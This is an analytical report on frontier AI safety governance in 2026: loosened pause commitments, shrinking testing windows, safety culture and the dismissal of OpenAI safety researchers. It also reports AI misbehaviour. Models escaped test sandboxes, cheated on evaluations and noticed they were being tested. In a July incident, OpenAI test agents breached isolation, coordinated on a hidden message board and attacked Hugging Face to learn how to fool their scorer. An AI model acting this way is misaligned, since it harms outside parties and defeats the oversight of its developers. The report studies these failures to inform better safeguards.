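Critics such as the blogger Zvi, who accused Anthropic of abandoning its earlier commitments, can make a strong case. A promise to pause matters most when pausing would set a company back, because that is when it will be most tempted to continue. Anthropic now promises to delay only when it has a comfortable lead or when its rivals are careful too, and in both cases it has less to lose by delaying. It also judges for itself whether the evidence about its rivals is clear enough.

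Anthropic's best reply is that the old promise might have given false comfort. The company says it could have made compliance easy by defining the safeguards for future models loosely, but that this would have defeated the purpose of the policy. Openly withdrawing a promise is better than quietly making it meaningless, but it still leaves outsiders with less to hold the company to.

The current version, 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July 2026 and keeps these commitments. Anthropic now adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations. When it first clarified this point in April, it explained that it had always been free to pause, but that is a much weaker assurance than a promise to pause.

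The policy restricts how Anthropic can use its rivals to justify its decisions. Suppose five companies sell models that could help the same criminal group make a weapon. If one company withdraws its model, the group can use another, so each company can truthfully say that its own model adds almost nothing to the danger, even though the group gets help if all five reason this way. Anthropic calls this reasoning marginal risk analysis. If Anthropic relies on it while the risk from the whole industry is high, its risk report must explain how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the report must be approved by the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent oversight body.

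OpenAI accounted for rivals' actions more directly in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to Anthropic's policy. OpenAI could lower its requirements if another developer released a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that this had happened, announce the change publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also committed to staying more protective than the other developer.

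OpenAI's clause depended on something a rival had already done, whereas Anthropic changed its policy in anticipation. But a promise to stay safer than the most careless competitor may offer little protection. If safeguards could be scored out of 10 and a rival's scored 2, a company that normally required 8 could drop to 3 and still keep that promise. Most of the protection would have to come from the condition about overall risk, which depends on the company's own estimate.

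### Pressure, learning or convenience?

A change like Anthropic's could have three explanations. The company may prefer to keep its promise but think that pressure from rivals has made doing so pointless or too damaging to its business. It may have learned that the promise was badly designed, in which case it would have changed it even without rivals. Or it may have wanted more freedom anyway and be using competition as a respectable excuse. More than one of these can be true, and people in the same company may have different motives.

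Anthropic itself cites both pressure and learning. Some of its earlier changes seem to reflect learning, while others could also be explained by convenience. In May 2025, the same month it first applied its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, the company excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that the security standard had to cover. It explained that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting access to unguarded models, and that the few employees able to steal a model hardly affected this risk. The explanation is reasonable, but the change also made the standard easier to meet just as it began to apply.

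Other changes made the policy stricter. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. In July it began requiring itself to disclose every redaction in the public reports, but it also stopped requiring that all staff with regular clearance receive the full text, and instead required that at least 200 employees receive it.

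Also in July, Anthropic revised its definition of dramatic progress in AI research. Steady overall progress no longer counts as dramatic acceleration, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. The company said it wanted to identify when AI starts to improve itself dramatically, and that this point had been difficult to define. The commitments to delay depend on this definition, so a narrower version could make them apply later.

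The timing test that Barkett and colleagues proposed is one way to distinguish these explanations. But frontier developers release models so often that almost any policy change will come soon after a rival's release, whatever the reason. Drafts and minutes from before the decision would be more informative, particularly if they showed which arguments people made before anyone wrote the public explanation.

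Comparing changes that make a company's work harder with changes that make it easier would also help. A company that is learning should sometimes find that a rule was too weak and accept a delay or an expense to strengthen it. If nearly all its discoveries make its work easier, convenience becomes a more likely explanation for the changes. Similar changes at companies under much less competitive pressure would suggest that competition was not the main cause.

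The most useful evidence of whether a company loosened its rules because of competition or for convenience would come from a time when competition eases. A company that loosened them reluctantly should tighten them again when its rivals become more careful or fall far behind. Anthropic has committed itself to something close to this in its appendix, under which it should delay if it develops a highly capable model well ahead of everyone else, until it can show that the risk is contained. If Anthropic instead keeps finding that the evidence of its lead is not quite clear enough, competition was probably not the real reason it loosened its rules.

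## Can safety work keep pace with development under deep uncertainty?

Competition can make AI less safe even when policies don't change, because it leaves less time for the same work. In Hill and Stein's survey, structural biologists who imagined a rival cut months from their schedules but dropped few of their planned checks. Whether AI developers can safely hurry like this depends on how long it takes them to find one model's problems compared with how long it takes to build the next model.

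### Ten weeks between models

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a new leading model about ten weeks after its previous one. The dates below come from the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), and three system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models: Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

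| Developer | Model | Release in 2026 | Days since the previous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September | 84 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 69 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 | 26 June (selected partners only) | |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 69 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 | 17 November | 75 |

Google's record is less even. Fortune (2026) reported in September that the company had released four of its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models in 106 days, but had not yet released the flagship it had expected to ship in June. On 18 November Google released Gemini 4 Neon, three weeks after Gemini 4 Carbon. Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests models, wrote that Google was still speeding up its releases, but that Neon was only slightly more capable than Carbon.

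A company that makes small changes can test each one and still release often, but the changes are getting bigger. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR studied about 11 weeks of Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. During METR's study, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down.

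Money is one reason it is hard for safety work to keep pace with development. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of trillions of dollars, which they can justify only by continuing to offer better models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company's new safety requirements slow its releases. OpenAI did hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, but GPT-6.2 came out only six days later in the cycle than GPT-6 Astra had.

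### Days for outside testers

OpenAI spent six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in 2023. By April 2025, testers had only days for its o3 model, according to Financial Times reporting summarised in *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* (The Decoder) and *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (Chivers, 2025). People involved said the testing was less thorough. OpenAI's head of safety systems replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient and that the company had found a good balance.

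Outside testers have often had a week or so. The blogger miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected published figures, including these:

| Model | Release | Outside tester | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
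| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The list leaves out the many models with no published figure, and miclchen compiled it with an AI model's help and checked only part of it. Every window in the table is shorter than the 20 working days that the European Union's code of practice gives as the appropriate minimum for most evaluations of this kind, though the list doesn't show a steady decline. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take too long to develop.

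Access has remained uneven since then. Apollo had about three days with GPT-6 Astra, according to a second-hand figure from MindStudio, a software company. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-6 Astra before its release but had no early access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, the version of Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. AISI did test the next version. In the United States, a presidential order of June 2026 asks developers to give the government up to 30 days with certain models before other partners get them, down from 90. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) explains that the arrangement is voluntary.

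In November, OpenAI agreed to a much longer arrangement, in which four outside organisations study its models from inside the company. Apollo will have six people there for four months, according to Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. At its autumn pace, OpenAI would release at least one new model before they finished. Their findings could still be useful, because they are studying how OpenAI trains and monitors its models as well as how a particular model behaves.

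Testers also need time to check the repair. AISI's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a technique for getting past GPT-5.5's safeguards. OpenAI changed the safeguards and said its own tests showed that they now worked. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI couldn't properly test the final version. Outsiders therefore had no independent evidence that the repair worked.

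### Evidence that arrives after release

Three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government barred foreigners from using it. Amazon had reportedly discovered a jailbreak that made the model search for security flaws, which its safeguards should have prevented. Anthropic couldn't tell citizens from foreigners, so it suspended the model for everyone until 1 July. The company called the jailbreak narrow and said it gave attackers no more help than other public models did. The original testers might not have found the jailbreak even with another week, since it was new testers who discovered it.

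Six days after launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI expanded the system card's section on the limits of its alignment tests, adding that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in all settings. Nineteen days after launch, it revised some health scores because it had set up the tests incorrectly. Publishing corrections is good practice, but customers who chose the model on launch day had relied on the earlier version.

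Delayed evidence is most dangerous when developers build on a faulty model before they know about the fault. Anthropic discovered January's case of unauthorised access seven months later, after it had released Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5. If a fault takes seven months to surface and a developer releases a new model every ten weeks, it will release about three more models before it can learn from the fault.

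When feedback is quick, however, frequent releases can help developers learn. Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated test environment) and gave them more than 1,800 tasks, most of which they could solve only by escaping. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5 used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 39% of cases, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Anthropic made rapid progress on this fault, which it knew how to measure. But Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model that it was being tested. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear outside a test, and Anthropic says this suspicion makes the model's real behaviour harder to predict.

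Laws lag much further behind because a major law usually takes years to write and put into effect. Some existing rules use the computing power spent on training to decide which models need extra precautions, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that developers can now also improve a model by letting it compute for longer while it answers. A model below the legal limit may therefore have capabilities that only models above it had when legislators set the limit. The Report has also struggled to keep up. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, who edit the Report, explains that they had to publish an update between annual editions.

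### What incident counts can show

If haste is causing more harm, incident records might show it. The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). In *AI companies shouldn’t wait for failure to build safeguards*, Wray (2026) cites this rise as evidence that safeguards are falling behind. The OECD's monitor, which uses software to collect news in several languages, counted 435 incidents in January 2026 alone.

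The figures are weak evidence for that. Human editors review each entry in the AI Incident Database, and its coverage favours English-language media and prominent cases. Both counts can rise because journalists write more about AI or because more people use it. If the number of users grew by more than 55% in 2025, recorded incidents per user fell.

The counts also mix harms that have little in common. In one case from 2025, fraudsters copied the website of a bankrupt fabric retailer. Longer testing of a frontier model would probably not have prevented this. In another, xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler shortly after an update relaxed its filters, and a more careful check might have caught the problem. To measure the effect of haste, researchers would need to know which incidents came from faults that more testing would have found.

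### Risk, deep uncertainty and the evidence dilemma

A casino running a roulette table faces ordinary risk, because it knows the odds but not where the ball will land. A developer deciding whether to release a new model usually faces deep uncertainty, because experts can disagree about both the odds and what the model's test results mean.

In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks (METR, 2026). The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's ability depended heavily on whether it counted cheated tasks as failures, which may understate that ability, or as successes, which may overstate it. Running the tests again would not settle which is right. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had warned in *AI R&D-relevant model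 capabilities are improving rapidly* that such capabilities were also becoming harder to measure.

Automation helps a hurried developer find rare failures, because computers can run thousands of simulated tasks in parallel. But good results on those tasks are reassuring only if real tasks resemble them and the model behaves the same way in both. Alex Mallen, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make sure results mean much outside the settings tested.

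Companies often describe the remaining risk in words rather than numbers. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", because recent incidents had made it less certain. Two people could agree that the risk is "low" while one means 0.1% and the other 5%.

Governments face the same problem when they decide whether to regulate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, but evidence about its risks arrives slowly. A government that acts on weak evidence may entrench ineffective or harmful rules, while one that waits for strong evidence may leave people unprotected. The Report traces the dilemma to gaps in scientific understanding and to developers knowing things about their models that outsiders don't. Competition and slow institutions make it worse because they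 can prevent a good response even when the evidence exists.

A government can require companies to disclose what they already know before scientists resolve all of these problems. Companies have room to disclose more, since their average score on a transparency index fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. A duty to report incidents is also easier to repeal than a ban on a technology, so a government needs less evidence to justify it.

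### Release now or wait?

A government that waits for evidence usually lets releases continue, while a developer that waits holds its model back. Suppose a developer has a new model that may be safe or dangerous. With invented numbers, releasing it now is worth 10 if it is safe and −100 if it is dangerous. Waiting for more tests is worth 6 if the model is safe, because the benefits come later, and −5 if it is dangerous, because the developer finds the problem and has to pay for the repair.

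| | Model is safe | Model is dangerous | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 10 | −100 | 95 |
| Wait | 6 | −5 | 4 |

If the chance of danger is p, the expected values are

release: 10(1 − p) − 100p = 10 − 110p

wait: 6(1 − p) − 5p = 6 − 11p.

They are equal when p = 4/99, or about 4%. Above that, waiting is better.

Now suppose experts' estimates of p range from 1% to 20%. Releasing is better at 1% (8.9 against 5.9), but waiting is better at 20% (3.8 against −12). To get a single answer from expected value, the developer has to combine the estimates, and the answer can depend on the method. If two experts say 1% and one says 20%, the ordinary average is 7.3%, which favours waiting. The geometric average, which gives less weight to one high estimate, is 2.7%, which favours release.

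Another approach is to minimise the maximum regret, where regret is the gap between a choice's payoff and the payoff of the best choice in hindsight. If the model is safe, a developer that waited gets 6 instead of 10, a regret of 4. If it is dangerous, a developer that released it gets −100 instead of −5, a regret of 95. Waiting has the smaller maximum regret, and this comparison doesn't require agreement on the probability that the model is dangerous.

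However, this rule ignores probability. It would favour waiting even if the chance of danger were one in a million, so someone still has to decide which dangers are realistic enough to include. A less extreme version uses only the experts' range of probabilities. At 1%, waiting gives up 3 in expected value, and at 20%, releasing gives up 15.8, so waiting still has the smaller possible loss. If no expert put the danger above about 7%, this version would favour release.

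Developers also have options in between. Suppose a limited release to vetted users is worth 9 if the model is safe and −20 if it is dangerous. It then has the highest expected value when the chance of danger is between about 1% and 17%, which covers most of the experts' range. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in a similar way, at the government's request. A limited release also produces evidence from real use, which laboratory tests can't provide.

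### When a rival releases anyway

Suppose a rival is about to release a model with the same danger. If the developer waits, most of the harm happens anyway, so waiting is now worth −90 in the dangerous case instead of −5. The developer should then wait only if

6(1 − p) − 90p > 10(1 − p) − 100p,

which means that p must be above 4/14, or about 29%. All the experts' estimates are below that. A developer that would have waited at a 5% chance of danger will now release at 20%, although its model is no safer and its values haven't changed. Its rival can reason in the same way, so both may release models that each would have held back alone, much as both companies rush in the two-company game.

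The threshold depends on how sure the developer is about its rival. If the rival releases with probability q, the threshold is 4/(99 − 85q):

| Chance that the rival releases | Waiting is better if the danger is above |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4% |
| 50% | 7% |
| 90% | 18% |
| 100% | 29% |

Most of the increase comes when the rival is nearly certain to release. Even a modest chance that the rival will hold back therefore makes waiting much more attractive, and a developer that overestimates its rival's recklessness will take unnecessary risks.

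The regret rule still favours waiting. Releasing a dangerous model is now only 10 worse than waiting, but that is greater than the regret of 4 from holding back a safe one. If waiting also lost customers to the rival, and so was worth less than zero when the model was safe, the rule would favour release.

This assumes that the two models pose the same danger. A rival's release doesn't excuse a fault that exists only in the developer's own model, such as a monitoring system that doesn't work. If each model adds its own harm, holding one back prevents much more than a tenth of the damage.

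### What delay costs

The example favors waiting because it assumes that extra tests always find the danger in time. If they find it one time in three, the threshold without a rival rises from 4% to 11%. If they find it one time in ten, the threshold rises to 30%, about as high as when a rival is certain to release. If they never find it, waiting only gives up benefits. A delay is therefore worth little unless the developer uses it for work that has a good chance of revealing or fixing a fault.

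Delaying the release of an AI model can mean losing large benefits. Using an early version of Claude Mythos, Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, and about 50 organisations found more than 10,000 serious flaws in all, according to R&D World. Every month without such a tool leaves those flaws open to attackers. But Anthropic had given the model only to selected partners, so they got these benefits without a general release. Waiting does more harm than good when the danger is small and the benefits are urgent and hard to provide through limited access. Wray mentions medical discoveries and scientific advances, which indiscriminate limits on AI would put at risk. A short delay usually only postpones such benefits, but a patient who dies in the meantime never receives them.

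Delay also keeps people using older models with known faults. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a web page or document to take control of an AI agent. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 96.23%, so it failed about 18 times as often. If faults like this do users 5 units of harm while the developer waits, the threshold in the example rises from 4% to 9%. This harm outweighs the benefit of delay when the new model fixes a common fault and adds few dangerous abilities. GPT-6 Astra doesn't meet the second condition, because it was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's highest level of cyber capability. When a new model both fixes a common fault and adds dangerous abilities, the developer can try to apply the safer training to the older model.

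The third drawback of delaying a release is a sudden jump later. If the company continues its research during the delay, the public eventually gets several improvements at once and has less time to adjust to each. OpenAI's customers went from GPT-6 to GPT-6.2 without using GPT-6.1. When research moves twice as fast, a three-month delay leads to a jump roughly twice as large. Pausing training as well would avoid much of this, but a rival might continue, and better chips could speed up the work when it resumed. The harm from the later jump is likely to outweigh the benefit of the delay if capabilities keep growing in the meantime but safety research and public defences don't.

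## Safety culture in AI companies and the July 2026 incident at OpenAI

Extra time for testing helps only if people report what they find and someone with authority acts on it. Whether they do depends on the company's safety culture, which outsiders rarely see because it consists largely of habits and private conversations. Outsiders usually learn more about it from how people treated a warning before something went wrong than from company policies or what staff say. OpenAI has published an unusually detailed record of how its staff treated such warnings. In the six weeks before its models broke into Hugging Face, staff noticed signs of trouble three times, and each time the tests continued or soon resumed.

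### Scoring what companies write down

A company's published safety framework is the easiest thing to examine. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scores the frameworks of 12 AI companies on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives each company a score on each criterion (780 scores in all), quotes the passages behind each score and suggests an improvement.

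Overall results ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues also worked out what a company would score if it copied the best practice of every other company:

| Area | Median company | Company that copied the best of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

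Risk culture is one part of governance, along with decision-making, internal challenge, audit, board oversight and transparency. Governance has the widest gap between ordinary and best practice. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, whereas researchers are still developing some of the methods for analysing AI risk. Companies could therefore improve their governance without waiting for scientific advances, but few have. The median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was 0%, and seven of the 12 companies scored 0% for involving internal auditors.

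These scores measure documents, and practice may differ. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that they scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. A careless company with skilled policy writers could therefore outscore a careful one that writes little down. Written promises are an especially poor guide to culture, because even when a framework says that anyone may raise a concern, employees learn whether they can rely on that by seeing what happens to the first colleague who does.

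Vague wording further weakens the documents. Most of the companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, though it is unclear what would count as a violation. The threat of a fine gives companies a reason to follow their frameworks, but also to write vague commitments that are hard to violate.

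### Sending in auditors

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that independent auditors should examine AI companies' information security, their internal use of AI and the way they make safety decisions, as well as the models they sell. Six months before the attack on Hugging Face, they warned that a model can cause harm even if its developer never releases it to outsiders.

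Auditors would read governance records, interview staff and see how the company divides its computing power. They would assess slow-changing things such as safety culture periodically, with extra reviews after serious incidents or major releases. They would choose their own criteria, and the company could correct factual errors but not steer the conclusions.

An auditor studying safety culture might pick 20 safety alerts at random and follow each one from the person who noticed it to the person who closed it. That would show how often a warning reached somebody who could stop the work, which policy documents can't show.

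Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, the lowest of which matches the best current practice. They want the leading developers to reach the next level soon, where auditors would see more of the company's confidential information and depend less on its word. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody can do this yet.

Companies have taken some steps towards such audits. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot review for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risk from AI agents that the companies used internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. The review period ended on 16 March, about two months before OpenAI's staff noticed the first sign of trouble.

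Interviews are useful only if employees feel free to talk. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in autumn 2026, and the researchers said colleagues had become afraid to talk.

### Three dismissals and two accounts

Staff at AI companies had worried about retaliation for years. In June 2024, more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for "a culture of open criticism", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). They also asked companies not to retaliate against people who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

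OpenAI dismissed three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around 1 October 2026. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the main technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to study it. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. All three had publicly expressed alarm about AI. Wang had signed a petition to slow its development, and Balesni wanted companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't read.

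OpenAI says it did not dismiss the researchers for raising concerns. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), its research leaders said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described. They said OpenAI does not dismiss anyone for raising concerns. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company also referred to a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose specific reasons.

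*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal story republished by Hindustan Times, gives the researchers' account. OpenAI was looking for the source of a news report about the design of its Astra model. Its investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher whom METR had hired to help study the Hugging Face attack, and asked to see the three employees' chats with him on the messaging app Signal. Korbak and Balesni said OpenAI's leaders cited their use of disappearing messages when dismissing them. Greenblatt denies being the source, and all three employees say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company.

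Korbak also said that OpenAI gave its reason only orally, objecting to how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said that OpenAI dismissed her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier, then opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. A spokeswoman told the Journal that Signal was not an approved channel but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said that OpenAI had no problem with Wang's access itself.

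The two sides disagree more about motive than about events. Korbak says he used Signal to talk to Greenblatt, and OpenAI says there was more but won't say what. Even proof of a serious breach wouldn't settle the motive, because a company can punish a real violation more harshly when the people involved have been troublesome. It would help to know how OpenAI treated other employees who used Signal for work. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Zvi notes that most outside commentators believed the researchers and that current employees had not commented. Neither fact is strong evidence, since the commentators hadn't seen the investigation and employees may have stayed silent out of fear, loyalty or legal caution.

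Whatever OpenAI's motive, the dismissals could make other people less willing to speak up. If ten employees notice a fault and each has a 20% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody does is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If a dismissal halves each person's chance of reporting it, that chance rises to 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Korbak said colleagues had told the three that they were now afraid to raise concerns or talk to outside groups, though this is second-hand and comes from one side of the dispute.

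The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to reduce METR's access or end its work with the company. OpenAI's November agreement to let four outside organisations work inside the company is some evidence that it isn't generally retreating from outside scrutiny. But employees still need to know what they may tell these visitors. When Anthropic gave METR staff "employee-like access" that autumn, it told employees to share information with them except in certain categories, such as the architecture of its models. Korbak wants companies to adopt clear rules for talking to auditors. Such rules would help whichever account of the dismissals is correct, because employees would know what they could share and a company could point to the rule that somebody broke.

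### Legal protection for people who report danger

Since January 2026, SB 53 has also barred frontier developers in California from retaliating against certain employees who report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The protection covers staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and they need only reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists. Large developers must also provide an anonymous way to report concerns internally.

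If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. This is a significant advantage for the employee, because companies can usually find another reason for the dismissal.

However, SB 53 protects only reports made to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, someone with authority over the employee, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. Outside auditors and journalists are not on this list, so the law would cover a warning to a manager more readily than a message to METR. An employee worried about poor monitoring may also find it hard to judge whether it creates a specific danger on the scale the law requires. In the European Union, the general directive on whistleblowers has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

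### The attack as an accident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from the environment meant to isolate them, cooperated through an improvised message board, and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's technical report and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) mostly focus on the accident itself and identify problems with the models' behaviour, isolation and monitoring.

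Some of the behaviour came from training, in which models had earned rewards for solving tasks in ways their designers hadn't intended. The models also rarely gave up. OpenAI found that none of its models had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. Agents that could reason for longer were more likely to join in.

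METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for information about the automatic scorer, so that they could fool it. This is more precise than OpenAI's technical report, which describes the agents as looking for solutions to their tasks. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, but their reasoning showed that they expected the scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone. Because the agents mainly wanted information about the scorer, hiding the answers better would not have removed their reason for the attack.

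The isolation failed because the agents needed a shared service to install software, and that service had unknown flaws that let them reach the internet. OpenAI also had systems that read its models' reasoning for signs of danger, but they were not running on these tests. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, the company learned what its agents had done. Three days earlier, it had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's own data.

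OpenAI announced fixes for each of these problems. It is putting two separate layers of network controls around risky tests and training models to stop safely or ask for help when a task is broken. It now requires reasoning monitors whenever it trains or tests a tool-using model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but engineers had improved those monitors using what they learned from the incident, so a harder test would use a kind of misbehaviour they had never seen.

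An earlier alert would have helped only if someone had then stopped the tests. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm and people investigated it, but the test continued.

### Three signs in six weeks

A sociotechnical analysis asks why this happened. OpenAI's technical report describes three occasions before the attack when staff saw part of the problem:

| Date | What staff noticed | What happened next |
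|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI describes no response |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to a hacking test whose agents were using a message board and moving through the internal network | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that somebody had taken administrator-level control of the shared service | Staff took the service offline and rebuilt it, and the tests resumed on 7 July |

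The break-in at Hugging Face began on 11 July. OpenAI therefore had about six weeks to respond after the first sign, two weeks after the second and six days after the third. It concedes that some of these signs should have led to an earlier response, and that weaknesses in how staff escalated warnings contributed to the incident.

The OpenAI team in May and the responders in June had both seen the message board. But OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents on 5 July did not know about the board or the significance of the agents' communication. They treated the July outage as a security breach in a piece of software. They closed the known route, removed the stolen access and told the software's maker about the flaw. Rebuilding the service wiped the message board as a side effect.

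This was a sensible fix for the problem they thought they had. If they had known that agents in separate tests had been cooperating for weeks, they might have asked why, and whether the agents would find another way. On 8 July the agents set up a new message board and regained internet access. In terms of Leveson's STPA, the leaders' process model was wrong because they never received the feedback that could have corrected it.

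The decision on 27 June is harder to explain, since the responders did see the message board. They may have expected strange activity from a test of hacking ability and treated a warning sign as normal, much as NASA did with damaged O-rings. But one decision by on-call staff is little evidence of a habit, and they may have lacked a rule for when to stop. OpenAI says the agents' behaviour didn't fit neatly into its existing categories of safety or security incident. It is now defining which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve restarting it.

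OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after employees saw failures that earlier tests had missed. It restored limited access once it had built new tests and better monitoring. OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the same day it linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack. The pause suggests that OpenAI was willing to interrupt its work in some circumstances, so an investigator would want to know why it did not do so for the model involved in the attack.

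Under a new OpenAI rule, staff who receive one of the most serious alerts must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead, the reverse of NASA's practice before the *Challenger* launch. However, the rule depends on what counts as a false alert. On 27 June, responders traced the suspicious activity to a hacking test. If staff can close an alert because they have found a familiar explanation, the same mistake could happen again.

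Hindsight also makes the decisions look easier than they were. OpenAI has not said how many alerts its responders handled in those six weeks. Missing three signs of the same problem among only ten alerts would be hard to excuse. Among a thousand mostly harmless alerts, those signs would have been much harder to pick out, and stopping work for every alert would have halted testing. An auditor with access to the whole log could tell which was the case.

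### Why product safeguards were missing from the tests

OpenAI's public products had several protections that the test agents lacked. One blocks dangerous requests, another instructs the model to stay within its task, and a third uses a separate model to review risky actions before they happen. OpenAI later ran the same hacking test with the instructions and software of its ChatGPT product and found that models could be more than 100 times less likely to attack computer systems outside the task.

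OpenAI had a good reason to remove some of these protections. It wanted to measure the most its models could do, and a filter that blocks hacking would make a dangerous model look harmless. But this doesn't explain the missing monitors, since a system that reads a model's reasoning and alerts a person needn't change how the model performs. OpenAI could have measured its models' full ability while monitoring them.

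OpenAI says it had focused its monitoring on employees' use of coding agents and had monitored research less. It had also monitored many of its large training runs. Its protections were thus strongest where customers and employees used the models, although a model that escaped from a test could harm people outside both groups.

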